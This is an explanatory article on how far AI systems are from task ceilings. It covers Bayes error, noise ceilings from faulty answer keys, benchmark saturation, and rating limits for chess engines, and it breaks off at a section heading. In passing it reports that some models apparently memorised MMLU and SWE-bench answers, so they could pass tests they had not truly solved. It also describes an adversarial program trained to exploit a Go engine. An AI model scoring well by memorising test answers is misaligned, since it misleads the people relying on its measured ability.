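# How far AI is from the limits of different tasks, and how to measure it

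## What baselines and ceilings are, and how the distance between them is measured

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly measure progress by comparing new systems with older ones. This shows which system is better, but not whether any of them is close to the best result the task allows. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) argues for working out the best achievable performance instead, and measuring how far systems fall short of it.

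For example, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, trained a standard image-recognition network on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of clothing thumbnails. They scored it on how well it separated shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses from trousers, shoes and bags. The network got 3.852% of the pictures wrong.

To find out how low the error could go, they had several people label each picture. The thumbnails are only 28 by 28 grey pixels, and people disagree about some of them. Suppose 80 out of 100 labellers put a blurry shape in the group of shirts and coats. The best possible guess is the majority's label, but it will still differ from a randomly picked labeller's answer 20% of the time. The average share of labellers in the minority, across all the pictures, is an estimate of the error that no system can avoid.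 It was 3.478%, so the network's error of 3.852% could fall by only about 0.37 percentage points.

A *baseline* is the level from which one measures progress: chance (50% here, since each side holds half the pictures), an average person, an expert, or the best existing system. A *ceiling* is the best performance possible on a task under stated conditions, and *headroom* is the distance between current performance and the ceiling. *Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible system would make, because the outcome is partly random or the needed information is unavailable. For sorting tasks like this one, statisticians call it the Bayes error. The ceiling depends on the conditions. The original clothing pictures were larger and much clearer, and labellers using them would presumably have disagreed less, which would raise the ceiling.

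### Five ways to find a ceiling

The most trustworthy ceiling is a proven one. A full proof shows both that nothing can do better than the ceiling and that something can reach it. Checkers has such a proof. As AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes, researchers solved the game in 2007 by computing how it ends if both sides play perfectly. On an ordinary test, nobody can score above 100%, so the proof only requires a correct worked answer to every question. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has such model solutions for all its tasks.

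A proved ceiling is a true limit, but only for the problem as stated, and it can be of little practical use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, discusses the limits that complexity theory sets on how much computation a problem needs. Many of these limits concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

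Physics supplies true limits too. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). These limits hold as long as the physical laws behind them do. But a physical limit can be very loose, because it rules out anything above a certain level of performance without showing that anything can get close to that level. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of limits does not settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

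Where neither proof nor physics helps, researchers estimate the ceiling from noise in the data, as Ishida and colleagues did with the clothes. Sometimes the noise comes from errors in the answer key, even though the question has a correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, so a student who answered every question correctly would have scored 92%. This is a *noise ceiling*, a limit on the measurable score that comes from unreliable data. It doesn't show how good a system can become.

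*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates a ceiling from the accuracy of its labels. Each label comes from two "witnesses", automatic or human. A check found that 99.3% of labels were correct where the witnesses agreed, which was 62.3% of the test, and 93.5% were correct where they disagreed. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would be matching incorrect labels. The best model reached 86.13%, about 11 points lower. Because one listener checked only 197 clips, *TamilEOT* treats 97.1% as an estimate rather than a hard ceiling.

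*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows most clearly how uncertain such estimates can be. It studies GoEmotions, a set of online comments that people labelled by emotion. At least about a third of the error on this dataset is irreducible, so counting all of it as room for improvement is an overestimate. The upper limit on the irreducible share is much less certain. For the most accurate model in the comparison, that share is 39% according to a conservative estimator and 100% according to another. The first estimate implies that more than half of the model's errors could be eliminated, and the second that none could.

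It is also possible to fit a ceiling to each question separately. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, took the answers of 114 models and described the chance that a model matches the key on a given question as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ rises from 0 to 1, so P rises from a floor c (roughly the chance of a lucky guess) to a ceiling d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. Of 19,164 questions, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. A low ceiling often means the answer key is wrong. It can also mean that the question is ambiguous, or that it is too hard for every model in the sample, in which case the estimated ceiling will rise when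 better models arrive.

A fourth method is to fit a curve to past results and read off where it flattens. This deserves the least trust of the five. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that exponential growth is often just the early part of an S-curve, and gives the standard equation for one:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

In a logistic curve, a quantity A approaches a plateau K, and its growth rate relative to its current size is k(1 − A/K). When A is at 1% of the plateau, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no plateau, a difference too small to detect in most real data. Early data therefore can't show whether the plateau is a hundred times the present level or ten thousand times. The fit improves once growth has visibly slowed, but it still describes only the methods that produced the data, and a new method can start a new curve. Genewein and colleagues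 similarly caution that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, have predicted well over limited ranges but that some have broken down. The plateau of a fitted curve is a forecast and shouldn't be treated as the true limit or as a safe lower bound on it.

The easiest ceiling to find is the best performance yet seen. Strictly, it is only a lower bound on the true ceiling, though a very solid one if the measurement was sound, since it shows that this level of performance is possible. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest score of any model as a stand-in for the ceiling on 60 language-model benchmarks. That seems reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to index whether a test can still distinguish the leading systems. It fails as a measure of distance because the leading model always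 has zero headroom, however low its score.

### The headroom formula

To compare headroom across tasks, one divides what is left by the whole range between baseline and ceiling:

headroom = (ceiling − score) / (ceiling − baseline)

A system at the baseline has a headroom of 100%, and a system at the ceiling has none.

On a test of four-choice questions, blind guessing gets 25%. If a model gets 88% and the ceiling is 100%, the headroom is (100 − 88) / (100 − 25) = 12/75, or 16%. But if 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless model would score 95%. The headroom is then 7/70, or 10%, so more than a third of the apparent room for improvement came from errors in the answer keys.

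*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used four-choice test covering 57 subjects, contain errors. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of those questions, the ceiling would be about 93.5%. A model scoring 88% would then have headroom of 8%, measured as a share of the distance from the 25% chance baseline to the ceiling. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since some of the faulty questions are only unclear and a sensible guess may still match the answer key.

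Headroom depends on the baseline as much as on the ceiling, so a headroom figure means little without its baseline. If the ceiling stays at 95% but the baseline is an older system that scored 80%, the same model has 7/15, or 47%, of the distance left to cover.

The formula can also give a negative number, which means something is wrong. Ishida and colleagues got this result with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where one network made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. The labels explained this better than the researchers' first suspicion, that the network had over-adapted to the test. The original labels were based on the search terms used to find the photographs, but the researchers had estimated the ceiling from disagreement among people who saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Those people were guessing more, which made the task look harder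 than it was. When the researchers scored the network against those people's labels, its error was level with the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

A model can also beat a ceiling by memorising the test, and some models may have done this with MMLU. Gema and colleagues found that, in law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones.

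### Points, errors and factors of ten

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but eliminates nine in ten errors. The improvement can therefore seem minor or important, depending on whether you measure it in percentage points or as the share of errors removed.

Which one to use depends on how much an error matters. If a job has a hundred steps, each of which must succeed independently, a system that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 90% of the time. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by cleaning up parts of fifteen older benchmarks so that 100% is attainable, and then reporting the number of errors instead of the accuracy. On most of the cleaned tests, none of the leading models of early 2025 got a perfect score. These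 mistakes had been hidden among the few per cent of errors that people usually blamed on wrong answer keys.

The two scales also give different results for the clothes. The network's headroom was 0.8% when measured from chance, but about one in ten of its errors was avoidable.

Percentages can mislead even more for speed or energy use. With zero as the baseline, a machine running at 1% of a physical speed limit has a headroom of 99%. If it becomes ten times faster, its headroom falls to 90%, which sounds like hardly any progress. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), it has covered half the distance from its original speed to the limit.

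### Why human level is a baseline

Charts of AI progress often show human performance as a line near the top, but the ceiling can be higher. Chess programs, for example, passed the human world champion long ago. The position of the line also depends on who is tested. AI Impacts puts human chess ratings at roughly 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the machine. *MBABench-2.0* gives no human pass rate, because the figure would depend on the people's experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work.

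The human baseline also changes, because people become more capable with better technology and schooling, as Genewein and colleagues observe. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI survey, already describes AI as surpassing human-level performance. Akhtar and colleagues note that a benchmark does not become useless once systems reach the human score, because those systems may still differ from one another.

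On tasks where human opinion is the right answer, people do set the ceiling, but it depends on how much they agree with each other rather than how well any of them would do at the task. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tests how well models predict which faces people find alike. The models make one prediction for everybody, and people differ, so even an ideal model cannot agree with all of them. The study estimates the ceiling by predicting each person's answers from the group average. Including the person's own answers in the average makes the prediction more accurate than it should be, which gives an upper bound, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

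### How far and how hard

Headroom measures distance but not the work needed to cover it, a distinction AI Impacts draws between "performance" and "development effort". AI Impacts reports that chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1300 to 2800, whereas programs playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beyond the best one. The two improvements are measured on different scales, and the ratings could not have been used to predict how long either would take.

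A model from economics that Ord discusses makes the separation as sharp as it can be. In it, technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers, δ their productivity, λ (at most 1) allows for people duplicating each other's work, and β, which is above zero, stands for ideas getting harder to find. The model contains no ceiling, so the headroom is infinite. Yet with a fixed number of researchers the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) and falls as A rises. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves it.

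A task with little headroom can therefore still have *low-hanging fruit*, meaning improvements that take little effort for what they gain, while a task with enormous headroom may have none. The clothing network had less than 1% of its range left, but Ishida and colleagues had just picked a common design, and they list several routine changes that might still close the gap: a network better suited to such small pictures, altered copies of the training images, and a longer search for good settings.

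## Chess: measuring the distance to a perfect player nobody can compute

Chess has a strict ceiling, because every position has a best result that the player to move can force. In principle, one could find that result by working backwards from finished games, since the rules end every game after enough repetitions or enough moves without a capture or a pawn move. The final positions are wins, losses or draws by definition. One move earlier, a position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this step eventually gives the result for every position, including the one at the start of the game. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result they can force.

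Chess has too many positions for anyone to compute perfect play from the start of the game. Programmers have computed it for endings with up to seven pieces and stored the results in endgame tables. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and the usual estimates of the number of legal positions exceed 10^40.

The tables are reliable enough to decide tournament games. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 34% of the games in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs, or "engines", stopped because the tables already gave the result. Yet the tables hardly make an engine stronger. *From SF wiki*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, gives the result of a fast 50,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish 17.1, a version of the leading engine. The copy with tables for up to six pieces took 50.2% of the points,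 which is within the margin of error of an even score. If Stockfish still makes mistakes that change the result, most of them probably come earlier in the game.

### Games with exact solutions

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta showed that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The proof was feasible because checkers is so much smaller than chess. *Checkers is solved* (2007) puts the number of positions in checkers at 5 × 10^20. Chess has more than 10^19 times as many. Even for checkers, dozens of computers worked on the proof almost continuously from 1989, and the project took 18 years according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

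Poker needs a different method, because the players can't see each other's cards and a good strategy has to bluff with the right frequency. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) covers a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The program plays through the whole game against itself repeatedly. At every decision it keeps a tally, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done, and it shifts its play towards the alternatives with positive tallies. In one refinement, explained in lecture slides from Swarthmore College, the program resets negative tallies to zero on each pass, so it starts using an action as soon as that action does well.

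The resulting strategy isn't quite perfect, but anyone with enough computing power can check how far from perfect it is. The measure is *exploitability*, the average amount a strategy loses to an opponent who plays the best possible reply to it. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero. The hold'em program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game, according to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)* (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The dealer's advantage is a hundred times larger, at about 0.1 big blinds per hand. According to the Swarthmore College slides, Cepheus would still have a 5% chance of being ahead after a lifetime of games against an opponent who always plays the best reply. That is why Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, but not every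 situation that could arise after a mistake.

Exploitability is close to an ideal measure of headroom because it needs no other player for comparison. But nobody can compute it for a chess engine, because finding the best reply to the engine would take an impossibly large search. Chess players and programmers compare players with each other instead.

### The Elo rating

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the standard system for doing this. Each player has a rating R, and the formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

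E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal players expect 50%. A player 200 points ahead expects 76%, and one 400 points ahead expects 91%. After a game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. Turned round, the formula converts a score into a rating gap:

gap = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

Only the gaps between players' ratings are meaningful, since adding 1,000 points to everybody would change no prediction. A rating therefore depends on the pool of players it came from. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) publishes one volunteer group's rating lists for several variants of chess. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on the list for Fischer Random, where the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, and 3829 on the list for a related variant called Chess324. The 264-point difference doesn't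 mean that Stockfish is better at Fischer Random, because the two ratings come from different pools.

### Two estimates from Kenneth Regan

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, discusses the rating of perfect play in his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a player "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent. This limits how exploitable the player can be. If chess is a draw, a perfect player can guarantee half a point per game, and a top-class player falls short of that by at most a quarter of a point. A player that draws half its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest would just qualify.

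Regan thinks it possible, and even plausible, that the best engines are already top-class on ordinary hardware with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, provided they vary their play a little. If so, the Elo formula gives a ceiling at once. An opponent who holds the engine to 25% scores 75%, and

400 × log10(0.75 / 0.25) = 400 × log10(3) ≈ 191

Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that no player can have a rating above the 3800s. The exact ceiling depends on the rating list. Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3792 on the May 2026 CCRL blitz list (CCRL, 2026), which would put the ceiling at about 3983.

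Nobody can verify the 25% condition, since it covers opponents that nobody has built, but newer engines haven't refuted it. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 on Stockfish 18. If those gains add up, Stockfish 19 is up to 90 points stronger than Stockfish 17, which can be up to 191 points weaker than an opponent and still count as top-class. A few more releases with similar gains would show that Stockfish 17 was not top-class.

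Regan's other method uses the quality of the moves. He takes games by players with known ratings and uses an engine to measure how often they chose its preferred move and how much they lost on average by choosing something else. Both figures improve roughly in a straight line as ratings rise, so one can extend the lines to a 100% match, or to an average error of zero, and read off the rating there.

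Estimates of a perfect player's rating range from about 3200 to over 5000. The line for matching moves reaches 100% at a rating above 5000. But strong engines agree with each other on the best move only about 75% of the time, partly because many positions have several good moves, so a perfect player wouldn't match 100% either. Regan finds the rating at 75%, between 3500 and 4000, more believable. The line for average error reaches zero at 3193 for games from the second half of 2024, while a curved fit to games from January 2025 gives about 3500. Online blitz games give over 4600, which Regan lowers to around 3800 by subtracting some 600 points for the lower quality of fast play and at least 200 for the website's higher ratings.

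He then warns against trusting any of them very far, because the engine that judged the moves ran with limited time and depth, at a strength of about 3100 to 3200. He estimated that strength informally, partly from matches in which the engine, in this mode, scored over 75% against a program rated about 2900. An engine of that strength misses mistakes subtler than its own, so the data can't separate players above about 3100. This may also explain the figure of 3193. Zero error in these data means no mistake that the engine can detect, so a line extended to zero error could be expected to end near the engine's own rating. The top-class argument doesn't have this problem, which makes it the better of Regan's two estimates, but it depends entirely on a condition that he can only call plausible.

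### The bound from random play

It is possible to get a ceiling without assuming anything about Stockfish, by starting at the bottom. Imagine a player who picks legal moves at random, and suppose that chess is a draw. A typical position has about 35 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves. In the worst case only one move in 35 holds the draw each time, so the random player survives a whole game against a perfect opponent with probability 35^−40 and gets half a point for it. Its expected score is at least

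½ × 35^−40 ≈ 9 × 10^−63

By the Elo formula, the gap is then at most about 24,800 points. If the random player is rated 500, which is probably generous, perfect play is rated at most about 25,300. A version of this calculation that circulates online gives an expected score of 5 × 10^−62, which is nearly six times too high, but the error lowers the ceiling by only about 300 points because the Elo scale is logarithmic.

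The assumed game length matters far more. The average game in TCEC's Season 27 final lasted 82 moves, according to My TCEC Experience, and using 82 moves instead of 40 raises the bound above 50,000. But the bound drops to about 10,600 if the random player chooses among three sensible moves per position and is no better than the strongest human. The bound comes from putting round numbers into a formula that nobody has tested anywhere near such scores, so it isn't proven like the limits for checkers or poker.

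Regan's bound and the random-play bound differ by more than 21,000 points because they start from opposite ends of the scale. Regan starts from an engine that may already be close to perfect, with only a short gap left to cover. The random-play calculation starts from the bottom and assumes that a random player has a 1 in 35 chance of choosing a correct move each turn. In real positions several moves usually hold the draw, so the random player's chances of drawing the game, though still tiny, should be far better than the calculation assumes. Each tenfold increase in those chances lowers the random-play bound by 400 points.

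### How draws compress the scale

Near the top, the Elo scale has the opposite fault and makes differences look small. If the stronger of two players never loses and draws a share D of the games, it scores 1 − D/2. With 94% draws, that is 53%, so an opponent that never lost to an engine would be only 21 Elo points ahead of it.

The 94% figure comes from a test in *HERT book is drawish*, another TalkChess thread. Stockfish 16.1 played itself 500 times from a set of balanced openings, and 469 of the games were draws. Stockfish 11, several years older, drew 71% of its games against itself from the same openings. White's share of the points fell from 57% with the old version to 51% with the new one. We would expect both changes if chess is a draw and the engines are getting closer to perfect play. However, two copies of the same engine tend to miss the same mistakes, which then go unpunished.

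Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that ratings have a ceiling because a strong enough player can always draw, so nobody can be rated much above that player. He puts the limit at around 4000. The argument for a ceiling seems sound if perfect play leads to a draw, but the number has much weaker support. Friedel offers it as his own estimate, and a large part of the article consists of ChatGPT's guesses at why he believes it. A reader replied that he had got 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating draw rates, but a straight line through the draw rates of humans and engines together reaches 100% only at about 5200.

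Draws also make it hard to see whether engines are still improving, so testers now start many games from openings that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion among Stockfish's developers and users, explains that these openings are meant to reduce draws. It includes a match from such openings between two copies of one version, one searching 200,000 positions per move and the other 100,000. The first copy won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462, a lead of about 105 Elo points. Stockfish is clearly not playing perfectly, at least when it searches 100,000 positions per move.

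Draws have become less common in TCEC's finals because of the choice of openings, not because the engines play more carelessly. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in 100 games in 2019 and 36 in 2026, when Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41. A person chooses the openings, and *My TCEC Experience* notes that the engines have almost no freedom to depart from them.

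Another remedy is to leave the draws out. *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, also on TalkChess, describes a rating under which a drawn game doesn't count and the players start another. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder ran 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other engines. Stockfish won 8,829, lost 1,398 and drew the remaining 62%. It comes out about 98 points above its average opponent with draws counted, and about 320 points above without them. Neither figure is the true one, and a ceiling calculated on one scale doesn't apply to the other.

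Perfect play may not earn the highest rating. If the starting position is a draw, many first moves keep the draw, including some that give away White's advantage. A player that chose at random among drawing moves would never lose, but it would put little pressure on its opponents and might draw nearly every game against good engines. To get the highest rating, a player would have to pick the drawing moves that its particular opponents find hardest to answer, so perfect play doesn't have a single rating.

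### How long engines took to pass humans

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. It dates the start to 1957, when an early program reached a beginner's rating of roughly 800, but that figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not trace. The end date is firmer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. The highest human rating recorded by then was Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882.

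Progress didn't slow down at the human level. By July 2020 the top engine on the Swedish list had 3558 points, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, which was slightly faster than the average while engines were crossing the human range. But the leader in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) was only 17 points higher, and Stockfish 15 had the same rating as Stockfish 13. Engines may have been getting close to perfect play, but the compression from draws would flatten the ratings even if engines were still getting better.

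Thinking time is another measure of the lead over humans. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of his time. Later versions are considerably stronger.

The estimate of how much headroom is left depends almost entirely on which ceiling is used. If Carlsen's 2882 is the baseline and 3792 is the current level, engines have 17% of the range left under the ceiling of 3983 from Regan's argument, and 96% left under the random-play ceiling of 25,300. Both percentages treat the baseline and current ratings as comparable, although they come from different pools. The 17% estimate is more believable because it fits the high draw rates from balanced openings much better, but it depends on the assumption that no opponent could hold Stockfish to a score below 25%.

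### Hidden weaknesses

One reason to doubt that assumption is that ratings come from games against ordinary opponents, and a player can do very well against them while having a weakness that none of them looks for. Researchers found such a weakness in a Go program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won most of its games, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by steering the game towards rare formations that the stronger program misjudged. Human players then learned to win the same way, and when developers retrained the program to resist the attack, newly trained attackers could still beat it.

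The attacker beats the Go program, the Go program beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can fit this cycle. The Go program was also nowhere near top-class in Regan's sense, however high its rating, because it scored well below 25% against the attacker.

Chess engines may be harder to attack in this way. They calculate forcing lines very deeply, and a chess player who makes a small mistake can often still draw, whereas Go as usually played has no draws. In the University at Buffalo notes, Regan still guards against such attacks by requiring the engine to vary its play a little, because an opponent who knew a fixed engine in advance could find the positions it misplays and head for them every time. If someone built an attacker that held even a randomised Stockfish to a score below 25%, there would no longer be a basis for the rating ceiling in the 3800s.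 The attacker might still have a mediocre rating, because it could easily lose to everyone else.

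## Exams and coding tests: when a high score means the test is finished

Exam scores have a maximum, unlike chess engines' ratings, which can keep rising as long as the engines keep beating each other. Once the best systems get nearly every question right, an exam can no longer show whether they are improving.

A test can become too easy for AI within a couple of years. In 2021 OpenAI tested a language model on primary-school word problems. The model scored 55% and a group of children aged nine to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, and the researchers were elated. By 2023, OpenAI's best model passed the same test easily. The company turned to the maths section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, where the model scored 700 out of 800.

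### Saturation and stagnation

A test has reached *saturation* when the best systems all score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. A test is in *stagnation* when the best systems also score alike, but well below the ceiling. They may share a weakness, or the test may be too crude to detect their differences. A stagnant test can become useful again when a new kind of model appears, such as one that reasons step by step or uses tools.

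Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 text-only benchmarks, built an index of how tightly the best systems cluster. They take the highest score s₁ and the fifth-highest score s₅, both as fractions, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck alone could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The index S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The paper calls saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

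Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. Then √n is 100, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.49, and S is about 0.78, which counts as high.

The usual formula for the standard error divides by n instead of √n. It gives a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes R 4.9 and S about 2 × 10^−11. The same scores on the same test then show practically no saturation.

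If the questions are independent, the usual formula is correct, and a two-point lead on 10,000 questions is almost certainly real. Akhtar and colleagues replaced n for a practical rather than a statistical reason. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would have dominated the results. A better defence of the change is that many questions in a large benchmark resemble each other, and scores shift with the wording of the instructions, so the true uncertainty is larger than the usual formula implies. But there is no reason that √n should be the correct size of adjustment.

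In the paper's sensitivity check, switching from √n to n hardly changed the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. We can therefore put some trust in claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another. But the headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, depends on the formula and the cut-off. By the common 95% standard, the first and fifth models count as indistinguishable whenever S is above about 0.02, far below the 0.7 that the paper requires.

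The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where models stop improving well short of a perfect score. If the best model on the 10,000-question test scored 22% and the fifth-best 20%, S would be 0.89, higher than for scores of 92% and 90%, even though the models would get about four in five questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which comes from using the best observed score as the ceiling. Some of their 29 benchmarks may have plenty of room for higher scores that current models can't reach.

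*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) assesses whether a test is still worth running with one score that combines its saturation, its adoption by developers and its power to separate models. Benchmarks known to be saturated averaged 0.225, and those in active use at the frontier averaged 0.605. The score helps with choosing a test, but it doesn't measure how far models are from a ceiling.

### Which tests wear out

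To find out what makes a benchmark saturate, 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each of 60 benchmarks, such as age, size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public. Age and size had the most consistent relationship with saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks being more saturated.

The formula partly explains the result for size, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. With 400 questions instead of 10,000, scores of 92% and 90% give an S of 0.95. Larger tests are still useful because they can detect smaller differences, but the correlation doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

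The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls it suggestive. Age mattered more consistently in a regression that controlled for the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated exposure is the reason, since developers have had longer to optimise their models for older tests. A simpler explanation is that older tests were written to challenge weaker models.

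Keeping the test data secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. There was also no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and this finding is more convincing because it compares 28 benchmarks of one kind with 31 of the other. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age.

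### Wrong answers in the answer key

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, including mislabelled answers and test questions that had leaked into training data. Wrong answers in the key set a noise ceiling, as they did for MMLU, and a test can appear stagnant when the best models have in fact reached that ceiling. (On other tasks the noise comes from people who answer the same question differently on different days.)

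SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a perfect programmer failed all of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

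A model could still score above 84% by remembering the original fixes, which would pass even unreasonably narrow tests. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Narrow tests lower scores while remembered fixes raise them, so a model that scores 80% might be an excellent programmer whose correct fixes the tests rejected, or a weaker one that remembered some of the original fixes.

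Errors in a test tend to be concentrated in the questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions, made this worse by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. If that estimate is right, an expert who answered all of those questions correctly would score only about 71% on them.

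Few people can check the answers to very hard questions. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, published by the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

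Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath and originally had 50 problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of them and deleted seven. If all 19 errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was 62%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that version, so the model may already have been solving about 60% of the 31 problems without errors. The true maximum was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the scoring.

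Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the grading program for one problem. After the repair in January 2026, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved the problem.

Faulty problems can also distort estimates of a ceiling from repeated runs. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than a hundred runs of different models to see how many problems any of them could solve. The total had reached 57% and was hardly growing, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 2025 plateau was a limit of those models, and wrong answer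 keys probably contributed to it.

### A finished test and an unfinished ability

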